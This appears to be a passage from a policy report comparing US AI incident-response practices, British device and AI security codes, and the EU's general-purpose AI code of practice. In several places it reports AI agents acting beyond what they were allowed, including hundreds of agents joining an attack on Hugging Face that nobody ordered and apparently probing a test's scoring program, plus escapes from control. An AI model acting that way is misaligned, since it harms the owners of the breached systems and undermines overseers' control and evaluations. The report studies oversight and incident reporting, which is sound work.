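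Much of the text builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and on SP 800-61, its general guidance on responding to computer security incidents. The agencies cite the matching control in the framework beside many of the recommendations, so a company that already follows the framework can give much of the new work to its existing security team. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISSI also contributed its experience of securely testing frontier models and their safeguards, which is useful because government testers have to prevent the same accidents.

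The older guidance does not fit AI perfectly. Workshop participants warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently when they repeat the test. This makes the original records much more important than for ordinary software.

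Members of NIST's industry consortium commented on the practices through Task Group 8, which covers the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Organisations that run these tests know which advice is workable, but they also have an interest in keeping that advice undemanding.

### Leadership sign-off and outside audit

Under the second practice, a developer should carry out a structured risk assessment before it starts a training run, test or deployment, and go ahead only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The same applies before it resumes after an incident. It should then also record why it decided to restart and what remaining risk it accepted, and write a report on what happened.

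This gives the decision to people who can delay a launch, which an engineer with a deadline may not feel able to do. The written record also makes it harder for leaders to claim that nobody told them. But the condition is only that the leaders are satisfied, so leaders who tolerate more risk can approve a test that cautious leaders would refuse.

One assessment can cover several runs, according to the National Law Review, which published a law firm's summary of all ten practices. This is sensible when a company runs thousands of similar tests, but leaders then have to consider the risk of the whole batch. One developer reported six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, as Lebanon24 notes, or about one in 23,500. If that rate held for a batch of 5,000 independent tests, the chance of at least one incident would be

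$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{23{,}500}\right)^{5{,}000} \approx 19\%.$$

A leader might reasonably accept a risk of one in 23,500 and refuse a risk of one in five. The tests may not be independent, because a machine left connected to the internet can affect every test that runs on it, so several incidents may happen together. The reported rate also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

The agencies also recommend that developers have independent auditors and evaluators assess their protocols for controlling agents, monitoring them and detecting incidents. An auditor could, for example, stage a harmless escape without warning the staff on duty and time how long they take to notice. This test would be useful for a company that took 72 days to notice a message to the police.

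Outside experts can help after an incident too. The National Law Review recommends an independent forensic audit when a company shares information with the public. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and shows what an outside investigation can add to the developer's own account. The six companies that signed the White House Accord had already promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator. Unlike the Accord, the practices give that auditor a list to check against, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

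### Telling victims, officials and the public

Under practice 8, a developer should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including parties that were not the final target, such as a company whose server the agent used to reach another. The developer should give the victims' security staff timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the other companies involved, such as its evaluation partner and the owner of the computers.

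Under Practice 9, the developer first meets any legal duty to report to CISA or other authorities, then voluntarily tells CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it damaged. A conventional report on the Hugging Face attack might list the flaws the agents exploited, but CAISSI would want to know why hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered.

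The Vanguard USA reported that the last practice is to share details with the public where appropriate, as early as feasible. Other developers can then check whether their own tests have the same weakness. A company may have to wait until the owners of the vulnerable software fix it, since an early announcement could help criminals.

The TechRadar article mainly complains that the agencies wrote the guidance for the companies that run AI agents and not for the agents' victims. None of the organisations it lists were training or testing an agent when the incident reached them. The complaint is partly unfair, because practice 8 is meant to help victims, and a hacked company can use ordinary cybersecurity guidance. But a victim depends on the developer to tell it that an AI agent was responsible. The article therefore advises companies to make themselves easy for developers to contact and to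 keep their logs long enough to still have them if a warning comes late.

### Reports that the law may require

The new practices don't require companies to tell CAISSI or the NSA anything. Companies' duties to CISA depend on other rules, and state laws may add their own. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require only federal civilian agencies to report, though others can do so voluntarily. But some regulators and contracts require reports that go to CISA, according to a government filing on omb.report.

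A much broader duty will come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. CISA's final rule under the act was in its last government review on 1 October 2026, and will probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The rule will generally require all but small businesses in 16 sectors, including information technology, to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

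CIRCIA may still not require a report from the company that knows the most. The duty falls on a company that experiences a cyber incident, which is most clearly the victim when an agent breaks into someone else's system. The developer could argue that its own systems worked normally. The 72-hour limit also does little about slow detection, because it starts only when the company believes there has been an incident. A victim that first hears of a breach on day 84 could report it on day 87 and be on time.

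A report to CAISSI would not automatically replace one to CISA. The rule exempts companies that have already reported to another federal agency only if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. Congress is also considering a Senate bill that would make large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours.

### What a company gains or risks by reporting

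CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* asks every organisation to report cyber incidents, whether or not the law requires it, because reports help government and industry understand the threats they face. Most of that benefit goes to organisations other than the one reporting. Suppose five developers each have one near-miss a year. Reporting one costs \$200,000 in staff and legal time and saves each of the other four \$100,000. If everyone reports, each developer spends \$200,000 and gains \$400,000. But a developer that stops reporting saves its own \$200,000 and still receives the others' reports, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

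Companies also benefit from reporting incidents. CAISI or the NSA may recognise the problem from another case and suggest a remedy. Reporting promptly also looks much better than being found out later, and a developer cannot count on secrecy when an incident has a victim. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. Near-misses are much easier to keep secret because nobody outside the company has noticed anything. Reports of near-misses could also prevent the next incident, so companies have the least incentive to share the information that might do the most good.

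Reporting an incident to the government carries considerable legal risks. Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026) warns that congressional investigators may compare what a company told CISA and other agencies with its later testimony. Congress also generally maintains that common-law privileges, such as the confidentiality of legal advice, do not limit its power to obtain information. An honest early report can easily be wrong, particularly about why an agent acted. According to one account of the Hugging Face attack, the agents were looking for solutions to problems they could not solve, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. A company can reduce this risk by separating what its logs show from what it suspects, and by sending a correction when it learns more.

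Lawyers may also discourage candour. The agencies do not address legal privilege, and the National Law Review suggests that companies conduct some investigations under a lawyer's direction to protect the results. It also advises them to reconcile the recommended records with their privacy obligations before an incident. This advice is reasonable for a company that expects a lawsuit, but if its lawyers treat every transcript as secret, the victims and CAISSI will get much less information than practices 8 and 9 recommend.

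A developer may also fear that a report will lead to restrictions, as Anthropic's dispute over Fable 5 suggests. CAISSI's closeness to the White House will not reassure a company on bad terms with the administration. In aviation, a penalty waiver for pilots who report their own mistakes addresses a similar fear, but voluntary guidance cannot offer that protection against other agencies or the courts. Congress could provide it, for example by barring regulators from penalizing a company solely on the basis of a near-miss report.

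### From voluntary practice to contract

The NSA and the other agencies "strongly encourage" all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, and the NSA singled out those that protect the defence industry's systems. The Accord's signatories have another reason to adopt them, because they promised to ensure that their models do not break into other computer systems. They made that promise 17 days before the agencies published any detailed advice on how to keep it.

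Frances Green, a lawyer and a member of a task force in NIST's consortium, expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. She predicted in the National Law Review that the new definitions would shape contracts, insurers' questionnaires and the evidence that parties demand in lawsuits. The definitions may well spread faster than the practices. A bank that buys an AI agent can easily write "notify us of any control incident within three days" into the contract, but most banks lack the expertise to check the supplier's risk assessments. Participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on notifying customers and on each supplier's responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

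Most of the victims in 2026 were not running the agents that reached their systems, so developers' contracts with customers would not have helped them. A victim who has no contract with the developer has to rely on negligence law or on a statute. NIST's planned update to SP 800-61 may help with negligence claims. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI systems. Many more organisations use SP 800-61 than will ever train a frontier model, so if the advice on reporting became part of it, a developer would find it harder to argue in court that telling the victims was an unusual precaution.

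## British security codes that became standards and law

The American incident practices are too new for anyone to know whether contracts or courts will give them legal force. Outside AI, Britain has already turned some voluntary security advice into law. The government published the advice in 2018 for makers of internet-connected consumer devices, such as baby monitors, smart speakers and door locks, and part of it has been law since April 2024. AI security advice has begun to develop in the same way, with a voluntary code in January 2025 and a European standard at the end of that year, but none of it has become law.

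### Thirteen guidelines for connected devices

Many connected devices used to come with the same username and password on every unit, often "admin" and "admin". Manufacturers expected buyers to change them, but many never did. Anyone who knew the defaults, even someone in another country, could log in to a camera and spy on its owner, or add the camera to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that can flood a website with traffic until it stops working.

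The UK government published its *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* on 14 October 2018. The code has 13 guidelines for everyday objects with an internet connection (the "internet of things", or IoT), on topics from encryption to deleting personal data. The government put passwords, the reporting of security flaws and software updates first because it expected these to bring the largest benefits in the short term. It described the results it wanted and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

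ETSI, a European standards organisation with more than 900 members, published a technical specification on the same subject in February 2019, according to the UK government's *ETSI industry standard based on the Code of Practice*. It then turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 303 645, which it adopted on 19 June 2020. National standards bodies had until 31 March 2021 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

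ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020) covers the same 13 topics as the code but divides them into numbered provisions. Some are requirements, and others are recommendations that a manufacturer can skip if it records why. In October 2021 ETSI added a test specification (ETSI, 2021). According to *Consumer IoT*, a page from the German cyber security agency BSI, the specification contains test cases for every provision, so a manufacturer can assess its own product or pay a laboratory to do it.

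Other governments could use this work without passing a law. Finland launched a security label for connected devices in November 2019, and its officials helped develop the standard. By June 2020 they had awarded the label to products including fitness watches and smart hubs, according to ETSI (2020).

### Why the government gave up on voluntary adoption

The government started consulting on regulation in May 2019, seven months after publishing the code, and announced in January 2020 that it would legislate. The UK government's *Government response to consultation Regulatory proposals for consumer IoT security* cited a finding by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, that less than 10% of consumer IoT companies followed guidelines on vulnerability disclosure, which tell companies to give security researchers a way to report flaws. According to Sophos' *IoT devices must protect consumers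 from cyberharm says UK government*, a 2020 report by the same foundation put the figure at one in five manufacturers.

The share had probably doubled, but about four in five manufacturers still had no such system two years after the code. In its 2020 call for views, the UK government said change had "not been swift enough". It also described adoption of the guidelines as widespread, which is hard to reconcile with a share of one in five unless it was also counting other governments and standards bodies. In April 2021 it published its *Government response to the call for views* (2021), alongside a statement in which a minister told the UK Parliament that poor security practices "remain commonplace".

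Both figures measure only one of the 13 guidelines, so they are weak evidence about the rest. But vulnerability disclosure is a revealing guideline to measure because the code described it as simple to implement. According to the UK government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, manufacturers and industry representatives found the proposed legal requirements generally straightforward, except the one to state how long a product would receive updates.

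Cost was therefore probably not the main obstacle. In the condition $C < R + F + D$, $C$ was low but the benefits were close to zero. A buyer comparing two baby monitors can see the price and picture quality, but not how each manufacturer handles reports of security flaws. If criminals use a monitor in a botnet to take a shop's website offline, the shop bears the loss and is unlikely to trace it to the manufacturer.

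The government also considered requiring every device to carry a positive or negative security label. The UK government's *Impact Assessment* preferred a minimum level of security instead. This makes sense because someone might buy a camera with a negative label to save money, and the camera could then be used in a botnet to attack someone else.

### Three of the thirteen guidelines become law

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law with Royal Assent on 6 December 2022, according to its Explanatory Notes. The act lets ministers set security requirements through regulations, so the technical details are in the UK government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023). A minister signed the regulations on 14 September 2023, and they took effect on 29 April 2024, five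 and a half years after the code.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the government's estimates of what regulations will cost, noted in *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2023) that the requirements were "initially based on the top three guidelines". Only part of each guideline became law.

| Guideline in the 2018 code | Legal duty since April 2024 | What the regulations leave out |
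| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No default passwords | Make passwords unique to each product or let the user choose them | Best practice on other ways of logging in |
| 2. Vulnerability disclosure | Publish a contact for reports and say when the sender will get a reply and progress updates | Fixing the flaw promptly |
| 3. Software updates | Publish the date until which the product will get security updates | Making the software updatable and the updates timely |

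Only the password duty changes the device itself, while the other two make manufacturers publish information. The regulations set no minimum period for updates. A manufacturer can promise one year as long as it says so clearly, but it cannot shorten the period later. If it advertises the product for sale on its own website, it must show the period as prominently as the main product details. Shoppers can then compare products, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to offer longer support.

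### How the password rule hardened

The password rule is the easiest to follow from one document to the next.

| Document | Wording of the rule | What a manufacturer risks by ignoring it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, 2018 | Passwords "shall be unique and not resettable to any universal factory default value" | Nothing under the code |
| Standard, 2020 | Passwords "shall be unique per device or defined by the user", except in the factory default state | It cannot claim to meet the standard |
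| Regulations, 2023 | Passwords "must be" unique per product or defined by the user, with the same exception and a list of banned methods | A penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

Suppose a manufacturer gives its cameras the passwords "camera1", "camera2" and so on. Each password is unique, so the manufacturer could argue that it has followed the 2018 wording, although an attacker who sees one password can guess the others. The standard also requires pre-installed passwords to be generated by a method that reduces the risk of automated attacks. The regulations explicitly ban passwords that count up like this, as well as passwords based on public information. They allow a password based on a serial number only if the manufacturer scrambles it with an accepted cryptographic method.

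A final clause bans passwords that are guessable in any other way that good industry practice would not accept. The regulations define good industry practice as the skill and care that people would reasonably expect of an experienced cryptographer. This resembles the standard of care in a negligence case, but officials can enforce it before anyone is harmed.

The rule also became looser about factory resets. Under the 2018 code, a camera could not return to the password "admin" after a reset. The standard and the regulations allow this if the password changes before the camera leaves its factory state. The owner can then choose "123456", because the ban on guessable passwords covers only preset ones.

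The voluntary standard still matters under the law because a manufacturer that meets its main password provision, and the one on automated attacks where relevant, automatically counts as complying with the legal duty. Manufacturers can therefore follow a text that engineers already know. But the regulations refer to the June 2020 edition, so a newer edition has no effect on this route until ministers amend the regulations. Ministers have since also allowed manufacturers to comply by holding a valid security label from Japan or Singapore. Britain and Canada could use the same legal mechanism for the shared security standards they planned in October 2026.

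The maximum penalty comes from the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*. If $W$ is a company's worldwide revenue in millions of pounds, its maximum penalty, also in millions of pounds, is

$$\max(10,\ 0.04W).$$

The 4% figure applies when revenue passes £250 million, so a company with revenue of £1 billion could pay up to £40 million. Officials can add up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues after the payment deadline. The penalty must be proportionate, and the company gets 28 days' warning and can appeal to a tribunal.

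Even a small chance of such a penalty can outweigh the cost of a cheap practice. Giving 500,000 cameras unique passwords at 20 pence per camera would cost the manufacturer £100,000. A 1% chance of a £10 million penalty has the same expected cost, whereas before April 2024 the expected penalty was zero.

So far, this case is good evidence that voluntary guidance can become law, but much weaker evidence that the law has reduced attacks. The government has until April 2029 to publish its first review of the regulations.

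### The AI security code

Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It worked on the code with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The code aims to protect AI systems from attackers, who might hide instructions in a web page that a model reads or slip harmful examples into its training data. A developer could comply with the whole code even if its model gives expert help with nerve agents. Britain deals with that danger through safety frameworks and UK AISI's tests.

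The 13 principles cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal, and most of them specify who should do the work. If a hospital buys a chatbot to book appointments, the company that built it is the "developer", which tests the chatbot for security before release and supplies updates. The hospital is the "system operator", which tests the chatbot again before patients use it, keeps logs and passes on the updates. Together they make sure that the chatbot can access only what it needs, such as the appointments calendar but not medical records.

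The code builds on guidelines for secure AI development that the NCSC published with the American agency CISA in November 2023. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* lists a risk assessment, literature reviews, a survey of organisations and 12 workshops among the work behind the code. DSIT also asked for comments on a draft between May and August 2024 and received 123 responses. Of these, 80% supported its approach, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

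These figures show that the code was popular with respondents, but they don't measure whether it prevents attacks. They also cover the draft's 12 principles, according to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, while the final code has 13. Unlike for vulnerability disclosure, there appears to be no count of how many companies follow the AI code. DSIT would need one to show that voluntary adoption had failed, and could start with the provisions that outsiders can check from public documents.

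### From the AI code to a European standard

DSIT planned from the start to submit the code to ETSI (DSIT, *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*). On 23 April 2025 ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, which expands 13 principles into 72 more detailed ones that a company can track. National standards organisations then voted to approve a European Standard, EN 304 223, according to ETSI. The standard came out in December 2025 (techUK, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*), and ETSI announced it on 15 January 2026 (CADE, *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements*, 2026).

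The AI code became a European Standard in about 11 months, compared with 20 for the device code. This may be partly because DSIT wrote the AI code with ETSI in mind. The department used "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards organisations do, and published an implementation guide for ETSI to adapt.

No British law appears to require companies to follow either the AI code or the standard. DSIT defines "shall" in the code as a requirement of the voluntary code, so even provisions that use the word are not legally binding. The standard doesn't seem to have a formal role in EU law either. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

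Contracts could make the code binding sooner. Under principle 2, a company that uses an outside provider should ensure that the provider follows the code. The hospital could do this by making the standard a condition of buying the chatbot. Some buyers may already do so, but most contracts are private, and there seems to be no public evidence of how many do.

### Why AI security is harder to put into law

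An inspector can check compliance with the password rule by buying two cameras. If both have the same password after setup and the user did not choose it, the manufacturer has broken the law. TBTech's *PSTI* made the same point about the device law, and contrasted default passwords with measures that are much harder to check, such as a careful review of a product's code.

Under one provision of the AI code, developers and operators have to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. No test can establish this completely. Suppose an inspector tries $n$ independent attacks on a chatbot and all of them fail. If each attack has a chance $p$ of working, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still consistent with the test at the usual 95% confidence level:

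$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 failed attacks, the real success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts at that rate would succeed about 30 times. The 0.3% limit applies only if the attacker uses the same kinds of attack as the inspector, and a good attacker will look for new ones.

Other parts of the code let companies decide how much protection is enough. Operators choose security controls partly according to cost and their "corporate risk tolerance", and developers give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection. A law can include a flexible test like this, as the password regulations do when they refer to good industry practice. But the test is harder to apply to AI, because developers are still discovering how people can attack their models, whereas cryptographers have had decades to agree on what makes a password guessable.

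Some provisions would be easy to enforce. Developers and operators are supposed to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, much as device manufacturers already must, and to write and test a plan for security incidents. Developers should also release cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether someone has altered a file. An AI security law could begin with these three provisions and leave the rest voluntary, as the device law did. Researchers who found a weakness would then know whom to tell, though the law wouldn't make a chatbot resist every attack.

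The speed of change in AI is another difficulty. The advice against default passwords was still sound when it became law five and a half years later, whereas advice on AI from October 2018 would have been four years old when ChatGPT appeared. However, ministers can amend the device regulations without a new act of Parliament, as they did to recognise the Japanese and Singaporean labels. Fast change is therefore not a strong reason to have no AI act, though it is a good reason to keep technical details out of one.

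### The dispute over a British AI bill

The government's 7 September 2026 update on AI included no general AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging bill to address severe risks to human rights, and for a single AI regulator.

The lack of a bill does not yet prove that the AI code has stalled. The device act received Royal Assent 50 months after the device code was published, and the AI code will not be 50 months old until March 2029. But the government announced its plan to legislate on devices only 15 months after the device code, and the AI code passed 15 months in April 2026.

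DSIT (2025) said in its press release on the code that it was working with industry and other countries to align security requirements for AI. This is a reasonable priority for a country that imports most of its frontier models, because a developer can meet one international standard more easily than a different law in each market. A strict British law might also lead some developers to delay releases in Britain or, unless the law required access, to stop sharing unreleased models with UK AISI.

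International standards on cyber security also do not address many of the harms that concern a human rights committee. If a biased system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person needs an explanation, an appeal and perhaps compensation, even if the system is secure against hackers. A single regulator could give them one place to complain; otherwise, they might have to work out which of several authorities was responsible. The regulator would need staff who understand welfare and policing as well as AI, or it would have to rely on the authorities that already do.

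Experience with devices supports the committee's view that the government should not rely on voluntary measures alone. Most manufacturers had no system for reporting flaws even though setting one up was cheap, and AI developers have less reason to adopt expensive measures that customers cannot see. But the device law was narrow, and ministers already had a finished standard and a test specification. A wide-ranging AI bill would cover many subjects that have neither. The government could first pass a short AI security act, starting with disclosure policies and incident plans, without waiting for agreement on the committee's other proposals.

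## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Britain published advice on connected devices and later turned part of it into law. For AI models, the European Union passed the law first. Its AI Act of 2024 sets binding duties for companies in broad terms, and a voluntary code published a year later explains in more detail how to meet them. A company that refuses to sign the code still has all of those duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

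### What the AI Act requires

This part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. The company that puts such a model on the EU market is its "provider". The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ computing operations (*General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*). Above $10^{25}$ operations, which would take 10,000 chips about 12 days if each did $10^{15}$ operations a second, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The Commission is reviewing the $10^{25}$ threshold.

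Every provider has four duties under the law's text in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- Keep technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office on request.
- Tell companies that build on the model enough for them to understand its capabilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

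Providers of open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, according to RGPD's *Article 55*. In addition, they must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. The Commission's list of risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

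These duties are binding but vague. The code is supposed to settle in advance many arguments about what counts as state of the art.

### What a signature changes

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to facilitate codes of practice (Akin, *EU Takes Steps to Develop General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). A provider then has three ways to show it meets its duties.

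| Route | What the provider does | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code of practice | Follows an approved code | It may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard |
| Harmonised standard | Meets a European standard for the Act | It gets a presumption of conformity with the duties that the standard covers |
| Other means | Chooses its own method | The Commission assesses whether the method is adequate |

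A presumption of conformity means that officials must start by assuming the provider complies. If they think its tests were too weak, they have to show that it broke the law despite meeting the standard. A signatory to the code can present its adherence as evidence, but the Act does not tell the Commission to presume that this is enough. Lawyers sometimes confuse the two. The French law firm UGGC Avocats wrote in *AI Act* that joining the code should give providers a presumption of compliance, but Article 53 reserves the presumption for standards.

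The difference may be small in practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission would look foolish if it fined a company that had followed the code faithfully. There appears to be no harmonised standard for these models yet, so the code is the only ready-made way to show compliance.

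The code creates no legally binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul Weiss pointed out in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. A signatory that skips a measure does not automatically break the law, but it loses the easiest way to prove compliance on that point and must persuade the Commission some other way.

### Thirteen experts and three drafts

Thirteen independent experts, not the Commission, wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office ran the process. The experts went through three drafts and missed their original deadline of May 2025.

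In April 2025, European digital industry associations pressed for a lighter code. In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), they asked for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" text and argued that Europe must not miss the economic benefits of these models. The final version came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply. A day later, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still studying it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*.

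The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

### The safety and security chapter

The third chapter has ten commitments. The first is to write a safety framework, something several developers had already done voluntarily. For each model, the company then has to identify the systemic risks, describe how the harm could happen, test the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. It must also add safeguards to the model and secure its weights. Before release, it must send the AI Office a report explaining its decision. The remaining commitments cover responsibility within the company, serious incidents and record-keeping.

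Much of this resembles the British government's 2023 paper on safety policies. But that paper let companies choose which practices to adopt, while a signatory to this chapter takes on all ten commitments. Companies also have to show what they have done to an authority that can ask for more, which their promises in Seoul did not require.

One weakness the chapter shares with those earlier documents is that companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they have to justify them. Two signatories could get the same results from the same tests on equally capable models and make opposite decisions about release, and both could plausibly say they had followed the code.

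Deadlines for reporting incidents are much more exact. A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so these deadlines, like the planned American 72-hour rule, do little to make companies detect incidents sooner.

### How one company's risk officer became a code measure

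Measure 8.1 of the code covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. In 2023, Anthropic's policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who checks that the company follows its own safety rules. Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' frameworks and found that few competitors had anything similar.

The experts who wrote the code asked every signatory to its safety chapter for more than the single role Anthropic has. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces the measure's four responsibilities to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The people in the table are examples.

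| Responsibility | Who might have it | What they might do before a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board | Question the managers about the remaining risks |
| Risk ownership | The head of research | Make sure that the tests and safeguards are finished |
| Support and monitoring | The chief risk officer | Advise the research team and check its progress |
| Risk assurance | An internal or outside auditor | Check independently that the other three did their jobs |

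The company has to describe this division in its safety framework. Under Measure 8.2 it must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer with two employees and no access to the model can do very little. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, which is much harder to check.

Even so, the text was not clear enough. The Commission published its report on these measures on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code, and said that companies most needed clarification on Measure 8.1. The report analyses the measure's wording and purpose and ends with a detailed checklist. An official can compare the checklist with a company's framework and ask about the gaps.

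The White House Accord includes a similar set of checks. Five of its six signatories are also providers under the AI Act, and four of those have signed at least the safety chapter of the code. Much of the Accord repeats what those four had already promised in Europe, where an authority can ask to see the paperwork. Under both the Accord and the code, a company can name the right people and its chief executive may still not listen to them.

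### Who signed and who refused

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk, for unclear reasons, to 21 full signatories. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha. The AI Office chairs a taskforce where the signatories meet to agree on how to apply the code.

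xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. It said that it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright measures as overreach and thought that other parts would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had still not signed a year later. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either.

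### What the Commission can do

The Commission has a range of powers, given here roughly from mildest to most severe. The AI Office can begin with an informal "structured dialogue", and the Commission can then send a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also demand corrective measures or restrict the model's access to the European market.

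It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request or refuses access for an evaluation, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If $T$ is the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, in millions of euros, the maximum fine in millions of euros is

$$\max(15,\ 0.03T).$$

The 3% figure sets the maximum fine when turnover exceeds €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission would probably fine most offenders much less. Even if it fined this provider only €60 million, a safety measure that cut the chance of the fine by 20 percentage points would be worth €12 million to the company.

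Losing access to the market could cost more than any fine. Suppose the same provider earns a quarter of its turnover, €5 billion a year, in the EU. The provider would lose about €830 million in sales if the Commission kept its models off the market for two months. A company might treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but a suspension would be harder to accept because customers could move to a rival and stay there.

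The AI Office must wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, as the Maltese data protection regulator (IDPC) explained in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This delay applies to few of the strongest models, because most developers have replaced theirs since the duties began.

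### The first requests

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got its powers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by then. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the office, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

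In one set of requests, the AI Office asked leading developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, filling a gap critics had noticed in the office's first months.

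The office then turned to the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and on 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

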